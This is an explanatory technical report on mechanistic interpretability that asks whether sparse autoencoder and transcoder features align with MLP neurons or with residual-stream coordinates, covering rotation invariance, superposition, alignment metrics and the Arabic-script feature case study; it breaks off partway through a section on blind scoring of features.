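# Whether sparse autoencoder features align with neurons or with arbitrary residual-stream directions

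## Neurons, the residual stream and learned features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a list of numbers from partway through the larger model's computation and rebuilds it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers call the learned directions features, and many features track something a person can name, such as a language or a type of surname. SAEs are among the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs.

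A large language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and anyone with access to the model can read their values without training anything. If SAE features mostly coincided with neurons, much of the SAE training would be unnecessary. But someone who inspects the model one neuron at a time will miss much of what happens in it if the features point in other directions. How closely features match neurons depends on which part of the model one examines.

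### One token's path through a block

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vector passes through a stack of blocks, each with two layers. The attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each token by itself. Each layer adds its output to the token's vector, so the vector is a running sum of its starting values and all the layer outputs so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between layers that does no processing of its own. The residual stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In this report, "coordinate"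 means an entry of the residual stream, and "neuron" refers only to a unit inside the MLP layer.

For example, a toy block might have two neurons, A and B, and a residual stream with two coordinates, where the token's vector is (1, 2).

The MLP layer begins with a matrix, the up-projection, which gives each neuron a weighted sum of the residual stream's coordinates, here (1, 2). Neuron A has weights (0, 1) and gets 2. Neuron B has weights (1, −1) and gets −1. The layer then applies an elementwise nonlinearity, a fixed function that acts on each number separately. The simplest is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so (2, −1) becomes (2, 0). A second matrix, the down-projection, multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's output vector and adds the results. Neuron A's output vector is (1, 1) and neuron B's is (2, −1). The layer's output is therefore 2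 × (1, 1) + 0 × (2, −1) = (2, 2), which is added to the residual stream, moving it from (1, 2) to (3, 4).

Researchers can fit an SAE at any of three places along this path. The MLP activations are the values of all the neurons after the nonlinearity, here (2, 0). The MLP output is what the layer adds to the stream, here (2, 2). The residual stream is now (3, 4). In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) fitted their SAEs to MLP activations. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a large open release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, covers the MLP output, the residual stream and the attention layers' outputs, but not the MLP activations.

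Two papers on "SAE features" may therefore describe vectors in different spaces. The model units that features are compared with can also differ. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work compared learned features with entries of the MLP output, which come after the down-projection and are not neurons in the sense used here.

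### Rotating the stream, rotating the neurons

The three places differ in whether their axes mean anything, and rotation is the test.

Suppose we rotate the toy model's residual stream by about 53 degrees, so that any vector (a, b) becomes (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b). The token's vector (1, 2) becomes (−1, 2). The neurons' old weights would now give the wrong sums, so we rotate the weights too. Neuron A's input weights go from (0, 1) to (−0.8, 0.6), and neuron B's go from (1, −1) to (1.4, 0.2). Neuron A then computes (−0.8)(−1) + (0.6)(2) = 2, and neuron B computes (1.4)(−1) + (0.2)(2) = −1. These are the same sums as before, so ReLU still gives (2, 0). Neuron A's output vector rotates from (1, 1) to (−0.2, 1.4), so the layer adds (−0.4, 2.8) and the stream ends at (−1.4, 4.8), which is the old result (3, 4) rotated by the same angle. A later layer that read the original stream with weights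 (1, 1) got 3 + 4 = 7, and it still gets 7 when its weights are rotated to (−0.2, 1.4).

Every coordinate in the stream has changed, and the model computes the same thing. In symbols, let x be the residual-stream vector, U the up-projection, V the down-projection and Q a rotation, with Qᵀ the rotation that undoes it. Replace x by Qx, U by UQᵀ and V by QV. Then

QV · ReLU(UQᵀ · Qx) = Q · V ReLU(Ux).

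The new output is the old output rotated by Q. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) note in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* that Q does not have to commute with the nonlinearity, because it cancels just before the nonlinearity and reappears just after.

Doing the same thing to the neurons changes the layer's output. If we turn the sums (2, −1) into (2, 1) before they reach ReLU, both numbers are positive and ReLU leaves them alone. Turning them back gives (2, −1), whereas the original layer had (2, 0) because ReLU replaced neuron B's negative value with 0. The layer now adds (0, 3) instead of (2, 2), so the stream ends at the wrong value, (1, 5). Renumbering the neurons, unlike turning their axes, does no harm.

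The main complication in real transformers is normalization, which rescales the residual-stream vector before each layer reads it. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove that the argument still holds for a whole transformer that uses RMSNorm, a common kind of normalization that divides a vector by a measure of its length. Rotation does not change length, so RMSNorm rescales a vector by the same factor before and after rotation. For example, (1, 2) and (−1, 2) are equally long. The same rotation has to be applied to the token embeddings, every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, and the final matrix that produces the predictions. RMSNorm often also has a learned scale for each coordinate, which the next layer's input weights can absorb before the rotation.

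LayerNorm, an older kind of normalization, depends on the axes a little because it subtracts the average of the coordinates. That average is 1.5 for (1, 2) and 0.5 for (−1, 2). Ashkboos and colleagues remove this dependence by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which turns a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm one. Their method then rotates the stream so that its least important directions line up with individual coordinates, and deletes those coordinates. It removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, and the smaller model kept 99% of the original's performance on a set of standard tasks.

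Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested the argument in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They trained a transformer with an RMSNorm-like normalization and multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. Because of rounding error, the rotated models could not match the original exactly, and they were very slightly worse on average. The increase in loss was tiny compared with the baseline test loss of about 3.02, and smaller than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

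### Privileged bases

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines a representation as having a privileged basis when something about the architecture, such as a ReLU activation function, makes its axes special and so may make features more likely to align with them. By this definition, the MLP activations have a privileged basis. The MLP output and the residual stream do not, because the down-projection mixes the neurons together and its output can be rotated arbitrarily.

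They warn that features may not line up with the axes even when there is a privileged basis. Such a basis encourages alignment, but it guarantees only that the question of alignment makes sense. In the residual stream, by contrast, the architecture gives no reason to expect coordinate 17 to differ from a random direction. Training might still make some coordinates special, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspect that the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, does this.

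Alignment also comes in degrees. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls a representation basis-aligned if every feature points along a single axis, and partially basis-aligned if every feature combines only a few axes. Even when features don't match single neurons, one built from three neurons would be easier to inspect than one spread over three thousand.

### Why features might leave the axes

Superposition is the main force pushing features out of alignment with neurons. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Only n directions in an n-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, but the features interfere with one another, so when one is active,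 the others look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in a very small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. At most one of those five directions can lie along an axis. Once a network stores enough features, most of them can't lie along the axes, even if the architecture encourages them to.

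Superposition does not depend on a particular set of axes, and it can occur in the residual stream as well as among neurons. The pressure toward superposition may be greater in the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's coordinates by 100 to 1, and all of their outputs must pass through the stream to reach later layers.

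A neuron is polysemantic if it fires on several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. We would expect neurons like this if features lie in directions between the neuron axes, because each neuron would then take part in many features.

Polysemanticity does not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single neuron that can only be on or off. The text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token correctly and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore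 favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no feature directions overlap. They also trained models with very sparse activations, some with only one neuron active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

An SAE is an attempt to recover the features from the vectors that mix them. Let x be a vector from any of the three places. The SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from the active features:

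f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Here f lists the activations of all the features, E and D are matrices, and b and c are constant offsets. Each feature owns one row of E, its encoder direction, which detects it, and one column of D, its decoder direction, which represents it. The full set of features is called a dictionary. It is usually much larger than x: Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with up to 256 times as many features as there were neurons. Training adjusts the numbers in E, D, b and c to make the following loss small over a very large sample of vectors:

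loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared term penalizes poor reconstruction. The other term penalizes feature activations so that only a few features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. The decoder directions are fixed at length 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without making the features sparser. Newer SAEs often enforce sparsity differently. Those in Gemma Scope 2 give each feature a threshold below which it counts as off, and penalize the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations.

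A sparse autoencoder could simply rediscover the neurons, because with ReLU neurons, a dictionary with one feature per neuron reconstructs the MLP activations perfectly. Whether that dictionary also uses the least total activation depends on how the neurons fire. Suppose two neurons often fire together with the values (6, 8). One feature per neuron needs a total activation of 6 + 8 = 14, while a single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs the same values with an activation of 10. If the two neurons instead fire on different occasions, as (6, 0) and (0, 8), the shared direction fits neither case, and one feature per neuron works better.

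Rotating all the vectors x, and the encoder and decoder to match, does not change the loss, so the loss does not depend on the choice of axes. When SAE features do line up with neurons, the most likely explanation is therefore the model's activations, though the SAE's initialization and optimizer could also have some influence.

A transcoder uses almost the same equations as an SAE, but it takes in the *input* of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's *output*. The reconstruction term becomes ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖², where MLP(x) is what the real layer would have added to the stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe this training objective as the only difference from an SAE. They trained transcoders to trace how one feature leads to another through an MLP layer, which is awkward with SAE features because they tend to mix very many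 neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder replaces the whole layer and has a small number of features active at a time.

A transcoder also makes features easy to compare with neurons. Each feature reads from the stream along its encoder direction and adds to the stream along its decoder direction, just as a neuron has input weights and an output vector. For one feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Dunefsky and colleagues computed which tokens its encoder direction responds to most. The top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", endings of mostly Polish surnames. Transcoders are trained only on the layer's inputs and outputs, so if a feature matches a neuron, it was learned without using the neurons' values.

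### Write directions are not coordinates

A neuron's write direction is the output vector that the down-projection assigns to it. It is easy to confuse with a coordinate axis of the residual stream, because both are directions in the same space. In the toy block, the coordinate axes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), while neuron A writes along (1, 1) and neuron B along (2, −1). A residual-stream feature along (1, 1) would match neuron A's write direction perfectly but neither coordinate axis.

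Rotating the residual stream can change how closely a neuron aligns with the coordinate axes, but not how closely it aligns with an SAE feature. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 for parallel and 0 for perpendicular. Neuron A's write direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each coordinate axis. After the 53-degree rotation, the write direction is (−0.2, 1.4) and its similarity with the second axis is 0.99, although the model still computes the same function. The neuron's similarity to an SAE feature stays the same because the rotation turns the feature along with it.

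Most recent language models use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, one of them after a nonlinearity. The operation still acts on each neuron separately, so the axes remain privileged. But a gated neuron can take large negative values, which push the stream in the opposite direction from positive values. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign, with opposite write directions.

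Whether SAE features align with the model's own units is thus two questions. The first is whether features align with MLP neurons, either along the neurons' axes in the MLP activations or along their write directions in the space the layer writes to. The architecture favors this alignment but superposition works against it, and only measurement can show which effect is stronger. The second is whether features align with the coordinates of the residual stream. The architecture gives no reason to expect this, so any such alignment must come from training.

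## How to tell whether a feature lies along an axis

An SAE trained on a layer of 2,048 neurons gives every feature a decoder direction with 2,048 weights, one for each neuron. In practice no feature has all its weight on one neuron, so "aligned" has to mean much closer to an axis than a random direction would be. Researchers use several measures of this, each with its own chance level, and the same feature can count as aligned by one measure but not by another.

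### The largest weight

Let w be a feature's decoder direction, with length 1 and d entries. An axis has a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else, so the cosine similarity between w and axis i is just the entry wᵢ. The simplest yardstick is the largest entry, ignoring its sign:

largest cosine = max |wᵢ|

A feature exactly on an axis scores 1. A random direction scores more than 0, because the best match among thousands of axes is always a little better than nothing. To see how much better, take the standard recipe for a random direction, which Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also use: fill a vector with d independent Gaussian samples, then rescale it to length 1. Before rescaling, its length is about √d. The probability that one sample exceeds t in size is roughly e^(−t²/2), so about d·e^(−t²/2) of the d samples exceed t. That number falls to 1 at t = √(2 ln d), which is therefore the approximate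 size of the largest sample. Dividing by √d gives

largest entry of a random direction ≈ √((2 ln d)/d).

The approximation gives 0.16 for d = 512 and 0.09 for d = 2,048, slightly above the true medians of about 0.14 and 0.08.

These levels apply to one feature and d axes. More comparisons raise them, because the logarithm is then taken of the total number of comparisons. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the best match with any axis would be about 0.13. The same adjustment matters for write directions, which can outnumber the dimensions of the stream. One MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 neurons if each sign counts separately, and the stream has 2,560 coordinates, so a random direction's best match would be about 0.09. Shabalin and Piotrowski require a cosine of 0.6 or 0.7 to match a transcoder feature to a neuron, so chance matches are not a serious concern there.

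### Shares of the squared weight

The squares of w's entries add up to 1, so each square is a share of the whole. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, a post that repeats the work of Bricken and colleagues on an open one-layer model with 2,048 neurons, uses the share held by the top neuron and the share held by the next nine. It sorts features into three groups:

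- dense, if the top ten neurons together hold less than 35%
- 1-sparse, if the top neuron holds more than 35% and the next nine less than 10%
- roughly 10-sparse, for everything else.

The post calls this metric crude, and the cut-offs come from rough clusters in a scatter plot, but they are far above what a random direction would produce. In a random direction with 2,048 entries, the top neuron holds about 0.6% of the squared weight and the top ten hold about 5%. With 512 entries, the figures are about 2% and 14%. About 92% of the post's features count as "dense", a category that ranges from features that look random to features with a third of their weight on ten neurons.

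Real features are also spread less evenly than random directions. The cosine between two random directions has a variance of 1/d, or 0.0005 for this layer. A reader of the post measured a variance of 0.002, four times as much, among its more frequently active features. Random directions are therefore a convenient but somewhat idealized baseline.

The post measures the decoder because the encoder must also ignore other features, which can tilt it away from the direction of its own feature. Suppose one feature points along (1, 0), exactly on neuron A's axis, and another points along (0.8, 0.6). An encoder that detects the first and ignores the second must be perpendicular to the second, so it points along (0.6, −0.8). The first feature lies on neuron A's axis, yet its encoder puts more weight on neuron B. Bricken and colleagues saw this in three features for base64 (a way of writing binary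 data as text), whose decoder directions were similar but whose encoder directions tilted further apart. In the open-source replication, the median cosine between a feature's encoder and decoder was only 0.5.

Another problem with weights in the MLP activations is that part of a decoder direction can have no effect on the residual stream. The replication's model has 2,048 neurons and a 512-coordinate residual stream, so the down-projection discards three quarters of the dimensions. Two decoder directions that differ only in the discarded dimensions add the same vector to the stream, but their largest weights can be on quite different neurons.

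### Kurtosis

Kurtosis measures how heavy-tailed a set of numbers is. For the entries of w, if they average about zero, the formula is

kurtosis = d(w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + … + w_d⁴).

Kurtosis uses the fourth power of each entry, so large entries dominate. A random direction scores about 3, the value for a Gaussian, and a feature exactly on an axis scores d, the number of dimensions. Some authors subtract 3 and report "excess" kurtosis, so a random direction scores about 0.

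The kurtosis test is very sensitive. At d = 2,048, random directions have a kurtosis within a few tenths of 3. A single neuron with 2.4% of the squared weight raises it to 4, about nine standard deviations above chance. High kurtosis across a dictionary therefore shows that the axes are special in some way, but a kurtosis modestly above 3 is weak evidence that anyone could read the features off single neurons.

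Elhage, Lasenby and Olah compute the kurtosis of the entries in each token's activation vector, then average it over many tokens. If every feature points in a random direction, each contributes roughly Gaussian entries, and a sum of Gaussians is Gaussian, so the result should be 3. To check the method, they apply a fixed random rotation to the same activations, which brings the measured value back to almost exactly 3. A value above 3 implies a privileged basis, but they warn that a value of 3 does not rule one out, because Gaussian feature activations would also produce it.

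Vectors can also avoid the axes. A direction with equal weight on every neuron is as far from the axes as possible and has a kurtosis of 1. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports a similar effect in small image autoencoders whose activation functions favoured a set of evenly spaced directions. Activations in the smallest networks lay away from those directions, while activations in larger networks lined up with them. Testing only for large entries would miss vectors that avoid the axes.

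### Where the weight yardsticks disagree

The following directions all have 2,048 entries. In the second, one neuron has a quarter of the squared weight and the rest is spread at random over the other neurons. In the third, 200 neurons have weights of equal magnitude, half of them negative, and the others have zero weight.

| Direction | Largest cosine | Top neuron's share | Top ten's share | Kurtosis |
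|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.08 | 0.6% | 5% | 3 |
| One neuron with a quarter | 0.50 | 25% | 28% | 130 |
| 200 equal neurons | 0.07 | 0.5% | 5% | 10 |
| Exactly on an axis | 1 | 100% | 100% | 2,048 |

The second direction's kurtosis is about 130, against a chance level of 3. The one large entry contributes 2,048 × 0.25², or 128, and all the others together add about 2. This high score correctly indicates that the neuron's axis matters to the feature. The replication's cut-offs would class the feature as dense, which is also correct, because three quarters of the squared weight lies elsewhere and someone who looked only at that neuron would miss most of the feature.

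The 200-neuron direction, by contrast, has zero weight on nine tenths of the neurons, and its kurtosis is more than three times the chance level. But its largest cosine and top-ten share are no higher than chance, so those two measures don't distinguish it from a random direction.

### Correlation between activations

The remaining method compares activations instead of weights. Researchers compute the Pearson correlation between a feature's activation and each neuron's activation over many tokens, then take the neuron with the highest correlation. Bricken and colleagues did this over about 40 million examples, and Anthropic researchers later applied the same method to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

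Bricken and colleagues also tried picking the neuron with the largest decoder weight, but found this less reliable than using correlation. In rare cases, they found a similar-looking neuron by correlation that they had missed using the weights. They suggest this may be because neurons have different scales. For example, suppose neuron A often takes values around 10 for many reasons and rises by 3 when a feature is present, while neuron B is normally 0 and goes to 0.5 exactly when the feature is present. The decoder direction is then proportional to (3, 0.5), which gives A 97% of the squared weight, even though B is the neuron that tracks the feature.

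With 40 million independent examples and 512 neurons, the highest correlation between a feature and any neuron that would arise by chance is below 0.001. Tokens from the same text aren't independent, which raises that figure somewhat, but sampling noise is still a smaller problem than how easily correlations well above chance can be misread.

Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, and all of them fall inside the 1% on which a neuron fires. Treat both as simply on or off. The correlation is the rate at which they fire together, minus the rate expected by chance, divided by the two standard deviations:

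(0.001 − 0.001 × 0.01) / √(0.001 × 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

The correlation is only 0.31 even though the feature never fires without the neuron. The feature might be one of ten things the neuron responds to. A different feature and neuron that each fire on 1% of tokens, and share about a third of them, would have the same correlation, but each would fire mostly on tokens where the other doesn't.

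The correlation also depends on how strongly the neuron fires. If the neuron in the first pair takes the value 10 on the feature's tokens and 1 on its other tokens, the correlation rises from 0.31 to 0.96, although both units fire on the same tokens as before. A low correlation therefore doesn't rule out a relationship between a feature and a neuron, and the neuron may still fire on other tokens when the correlation is high.

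When one unit fires only on tokens where the other also fires, their on/off correlation is roughly the square root of the ratio of the lower firing rate to the higher. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, transcoder features whose weights match a neuron's fire about a third as often as the neuron (a median ratio of 0.34). The on/off correlation of a pair with that ratio can't exceed 0.58, however well the weights match.

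They therefore also use AUC, the probability that the neuron's value is higher on a random token where the feature fires than on a random token where it does not, with ties counting half. In the 0.31 example, the AUC is above 0.99. The neuron's value is a good guide to the feature, but the AUC is barely lowered by the nine tenths of the neuron's firing that occurs when the feature does not fire.

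### Rotating the data

Even a feature that scores well on all these measures might align with an axis because of how the SAE was trained. The loss function cannot be the cause, because rotating the data and the SAE together doesn't change its value.

To prove this, take any rotation Q and replace every data vector x by Qx. Change the SAE to match: the encoder E becomes EQᵀ, the decoder D becomes QD, and the offset b becomes Qb. The offset c, which belongs to the features, stays as it is. The new feature activations are

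ReLU(EQᵀ(Qx − Qb) + c) = ReLU(E(x − b) + c) = f,

the same as the old ones, because QᵀQ cancels. The new reconstruction is QDf + Qb = Qx̂, the old reconstruction rotated. Rotation preserves lengths, so ‖Qx − Qx̂‖² = ‖x − x̂‖², and the decoder directions still have length 1. Both the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty are the same as before. The argument also covers SAEs that use thresholds or count active features, since those rules depend only on the feature activations.

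If the data is rotated, applying the same rotation to all of an SAE's features gives an equally good SAE for the rotated data. The features have to be rotated along with the data. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) illustrates this with small transformers trained from different random seeds. An SAE trained on one model's residual stream reconstructed another model's worse than a constant guess would. After a single rotation of the second model's activations, the SAE's explained variance came within 0.025 of its original value. The rotations were far from the identity, but simply renumbering the coordinates would be about as far from it, so the result leaves open whether the coordinates themselves matter.

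That leaves the data, the SAE's initialization and its optimizer as possible sources of alignment, and only the data tells us about the model.

The usual initialization makes alignment slightly less likely. By default, PyTorch, the library most researchers use, draws each weight from a uniform distribution, which has no tails, so the largest entry of the resulting direction is about √(3/d). For d = 2,048 that is 0.04, half the largest entry of a random direction. Bricken and colleagues used this default. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) kept it for the encoder but drew the decoder from a Gaussian, which favours no axis.

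Initialization matters more when features move little during training, because a high or low alignment score may then reflect only where they started. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE performed well on standard metrics even when every decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In 2,048 dimensions, a direction under that constraint could typically reach a cosine of no more than about 0.66 with any axis, so it would fail a 0.7 cut-off regardless of the model. Initialization can also raise the score. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started a transcoder's encoder directions at neurons instead of at random, the share of features whose encoder direction had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%.

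The optimizer's effect is harder to assess. Bricken and colleagues, like most people who train SAEs, used Adam, which scales each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's gradient. Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that this involves squaring the gradient entry by entry, which does not commute with rotation. Adam's updates commute only with reordering the axes and flipping their signs.

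Adam's step depends on the coordinates used to describe the problem. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4), plain gradient descent moves along (0.6, 0.8), while Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size and moves along (1, 1). If we first rotate the problem so that the gradient is (5, 0), Adam moves along (1, 0), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when we rotate it back.

These differences can persist through training. Singh trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function but had rotated attention weights. The copies diverged at Adam's first step, and by the end of training the weight products that determine attention differed by 56%. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) found that even small rotations of the data could turn Adam's advantage over gradient descent in a classification task into a disadvantage. Neither paper studies SAEs,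 and it isn't obvious whether Adam would push their features toward the axes or away from them, since in the example above Adam's step was further from its nearest axis than the gradient was.

One control is to multiply every activation vector by the same random rotation and train a new SAE on the result with the usual initialization and optimizer. Its decoder directions can then be rotated back and compared with the neurons. Any alignment that remains must come from the data, because the coordinate axes the new SAE was trained in had nothing to do with the neurons. Comparing the directions with those coordinate axes before rotating them back is also useful, since any alignment there would come from the SAE's training.

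No published study appears to have run this control on an SAE. The closest precedent is by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, who trained whole transformers with random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. The control is unnecessary for some comparisons, such as comparing the features of a transcoder or a residual-stream SAE with neurons' write directions. The usual initialization and Adam might bias these features toward the stream's coordinate axes, but cannot bias them toward the write directions, which don't lie along those axes.

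### Neurons as a dictionary

A dictionary with one feature per ReLU neuron can have no reconstruction error, since its encoder and decoder can both be the identity matrix. Neurons that can go negative need two features each. A learned dictionary nearly always has some error, so it can improve on the neurons only by being sparser. The neurons' sparsity is measured by L0, the number of them active on a typical token.

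*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) measures description length in bits. Sending all 768 coordinates of GPT-2's residual stream, at seven bits each, takes 5,376 bits per token. Where most entries are zero, listing only the active ones takes fewer bits. With 2,048 neurons, each active neuron takes 18 bits, 11 to identify it and 7 for its value. With a dictionary of 16,384 features, each active feature takes 21. If 200 neurons are active on a typical token, the dictionary must use about 170 features or fewer to match the neurons' total, and that comparison leaves out its reconstruction error. A larger dictionary can usually use fewer active features, but each one takes more bits to identify.

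The residual stream's coordinates are also a perfect dictionary in this sense, but a useless one, because nearly all of them are nonzero on every token.

Whether an SAE benefits from features that don't align with single neurons depends on which neurons fire together and on the sparsity penalty. If k neurons always fire together with equal values, replacing their k separate features with one shared feature cuts the number of active units by a factor of k and the total activation by a factor of √k. A penalty on total activation also favors unaligned features under much weaker conditions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that if several axes are sometimes active together, a dictionary containing only axis-aligned features, including some spare ones, is not a local minimum of the loss with this penalty.

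This happens because the penalty makes every feature slightly too weak. Suppose two neurons have the values (6, 8), the penalty is 1 per unit of activation, and the loss counts half the squared error. With one feature along each neuron's axis, the lowest loss comes from activations of (5, 7), which leave an error of (1, 1) and a loss of 1 + 12 = 13. Now add a spare feature that starts on the first neuron's axis and is tilted towards the second by an angle α, so that it points along (cos α, sin α). Its overlap with the remaining error is cos α + sin α, which is greater than 1 for any angle between 0 and 90 degrees. Activating this feature slightly therefore reduces the error term by more than it adds in penalty, however small the tilt. If the feature points along (0.6, 0.8), it can bring the loss down to 9.5 on its own.

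This argument doesn't require the two neurons to be related. Even if each had a clear meaning of its own, an SAE with spare features would still lower its training loss by tilting one of those features. So when SAE features don't align with neurons, the penalty may be partly responsible, and the neurons aren't necessarily polysemantic.

A penalty on the *number* of active features moves features off the axes less readily, because tilting a feature lowers the penalty only if fewer features are then active. Suppose two neurons take the values (6, 8) on some tokens and (8, 6) on others. Using one feature halfway between them saves an active feature but leaves a squared error of 2 on each token, so it lowers the loss only if the penalty per active feature is above 2. A wider dictionary can have one feature for each ratio, which leaves no error and needs one active feature instead of two. But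 if a neuron fires alone, or with different neurons each time, this kind of penalty does little to move the SAE's features off that neuron's axis.

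## MLP features in two one-layer models

The first detailed comparisons of SAE features with neurons used two small language models, each with a single transformer block. Bricken and colleagues trained the first at Anthropic, with 512 ReLU neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* estimates that it has about 200,000 parameters, excluding the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions. The second is an open model that Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, used in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). It has 2,048 neurons and, by the same count, about 3 million parameters.

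After the MLP layer, a one-layer model applies only a final normalization and one matrix to turn the residual stream into a score for every possible next token, so researchers can calculate almost exactly which tokens a feature makes more likely. Bricken and colleagues warn that this simplicity may make their results less likely to carry over to deeper models.

### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues trained their transformer on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, and then trained SAEs on 8 billion MLP activation vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. Most of the analysis concerns one run with 4,096 features. Of these, 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million, which leaves 3,636.

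One of the remaining features fires on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Subtracting the feature from the MLP activations makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the model uses this direction.

Some models have neurons that respond mostly to one thing, and the SAE might have just found one of them. Bricken and colleagues checked this by searching for a neuron that matched the Arabic feature. Among the 20 examples that activated each neuron most strongly, Arabic appeared for only one neuron, in a single example. Eighteen of that neuron's other 19 examples were in English.

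The feature's decoder direction isn't concentrated on one neuron either. It has weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons. A random direction in 512 dimensions would have about 12 weights that large, so the feature is less evenly spread than a random direction.

The count of 27 alone is compatible with one dominant neuron, because the other 26 could each have a weight of 0.1 and together hold only 26% of the squared weight. The signs of the weights largely rule this out. The three largest weights are all negative, so those neurons' values fall as the feature gets stronger. Every positive weight is smaller in magnitude than these three, so no neuron whose value rises with Arabic text can hold more than a quarter of the squared weight.

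Even with weights on many neurons, the feature could still be a sharpened version of one neuron if their contributions mostly cancelled. To check, Bricken and colleagues looked for the neuron whose activations correlate best with the feature's. That neuron, number 489, responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is a small part of what it fires on. Many of the tokens it promotes most are Russian or Korean. They point out that it makes sense under superposition for language features to share a neuron, since a text is rarely in two languages at once and the features seldom interfere.

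They ran similar checks on three more features:

- The Hebrew feature's best match is also neuron 489, with a correlation of only 0.1.
- The base64 feature's best match has a correlation of 0.18, and also fires on code, HTML labels and parts of URLs.
- For a feature that fires on DNA sequences, DNA is a tiny part of what the best-correlated neuron responds to. The neuron with the largest decoder weight has no DNA among its top examples.

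The neurons may still contribute to the features despite these low correlations, but no one could identify Hebrew text from neuron 489's activations.

A second transformer was trained on the same data from a different random seed. In an SAE trained on that model, the best match for the Arabic feature has a correlation of 0.91, and the best matches for the DNA, base64 and Hebrew features have correlations of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.92. These features resemble features in the second model much more than they resemble any neuron in their own, which makes them hard to explain as accidents of one SAE's training. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other model is 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

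Bricken and colleagues picked these four features because their contexts are easy to define. They wanted to show that some features aren't neuron-aligned, and they remark that others might be, so the case studies don't measure how common neuron-aligned features are. But even if each of the 512 neurons had exactly one feature aligned with it, 86% of the 3,636 features would not be neuron-aligned.

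### Blind scoring of features and neurons

For a broader comparison, Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored a random set of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He interpreted each one from the text it fired on and the tokens it promoted. He then gave it up to 14 points, based on how confident he was in the interpretation, how specific the interpretation was, and how well it fitted the text and the promoted tokens.

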